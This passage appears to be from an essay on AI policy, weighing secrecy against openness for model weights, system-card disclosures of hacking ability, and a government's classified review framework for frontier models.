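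Kerckhoffs's objection to secrecy is much weaker for knowledge of how to build something. He was concerned with an enemy who attacks your system, but a rival who learns a weapon design or a new training method can copy it. Openness can't prevent the copying, so the case for keeping nuclear designs and model weights secret doesn't depend on the mistake Kerckhoffs identified.

A system card's claims about hacking ability are harder to classify. Hiding them would not make the model less dangerous to a hospital with old software, and would give the hospital's managers less reason to update it quickly. Publishing them alarms foreign ministries, as happened in Beijing with Mythos. But a ministry that learned of such a model through its spies would probably be more alarmed, because it would have no account of the safeguards and would wonder why the Americans had kept quiet.

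Officials could publish part of the secret review framework. There is a fair case for classifying the test questions, since developers could train their models on published ones and the questions might reveal what the NSA knows about particular flaws. Those reasons don't apply to the level of ability at which the government steps in, which officials could describe in general terms, as companies do in their safety frameworks. Smaller developers would then know the rules they had to meet, and foreign governments would know what it means when Washington lets a model go on sale, which they can now only guess.
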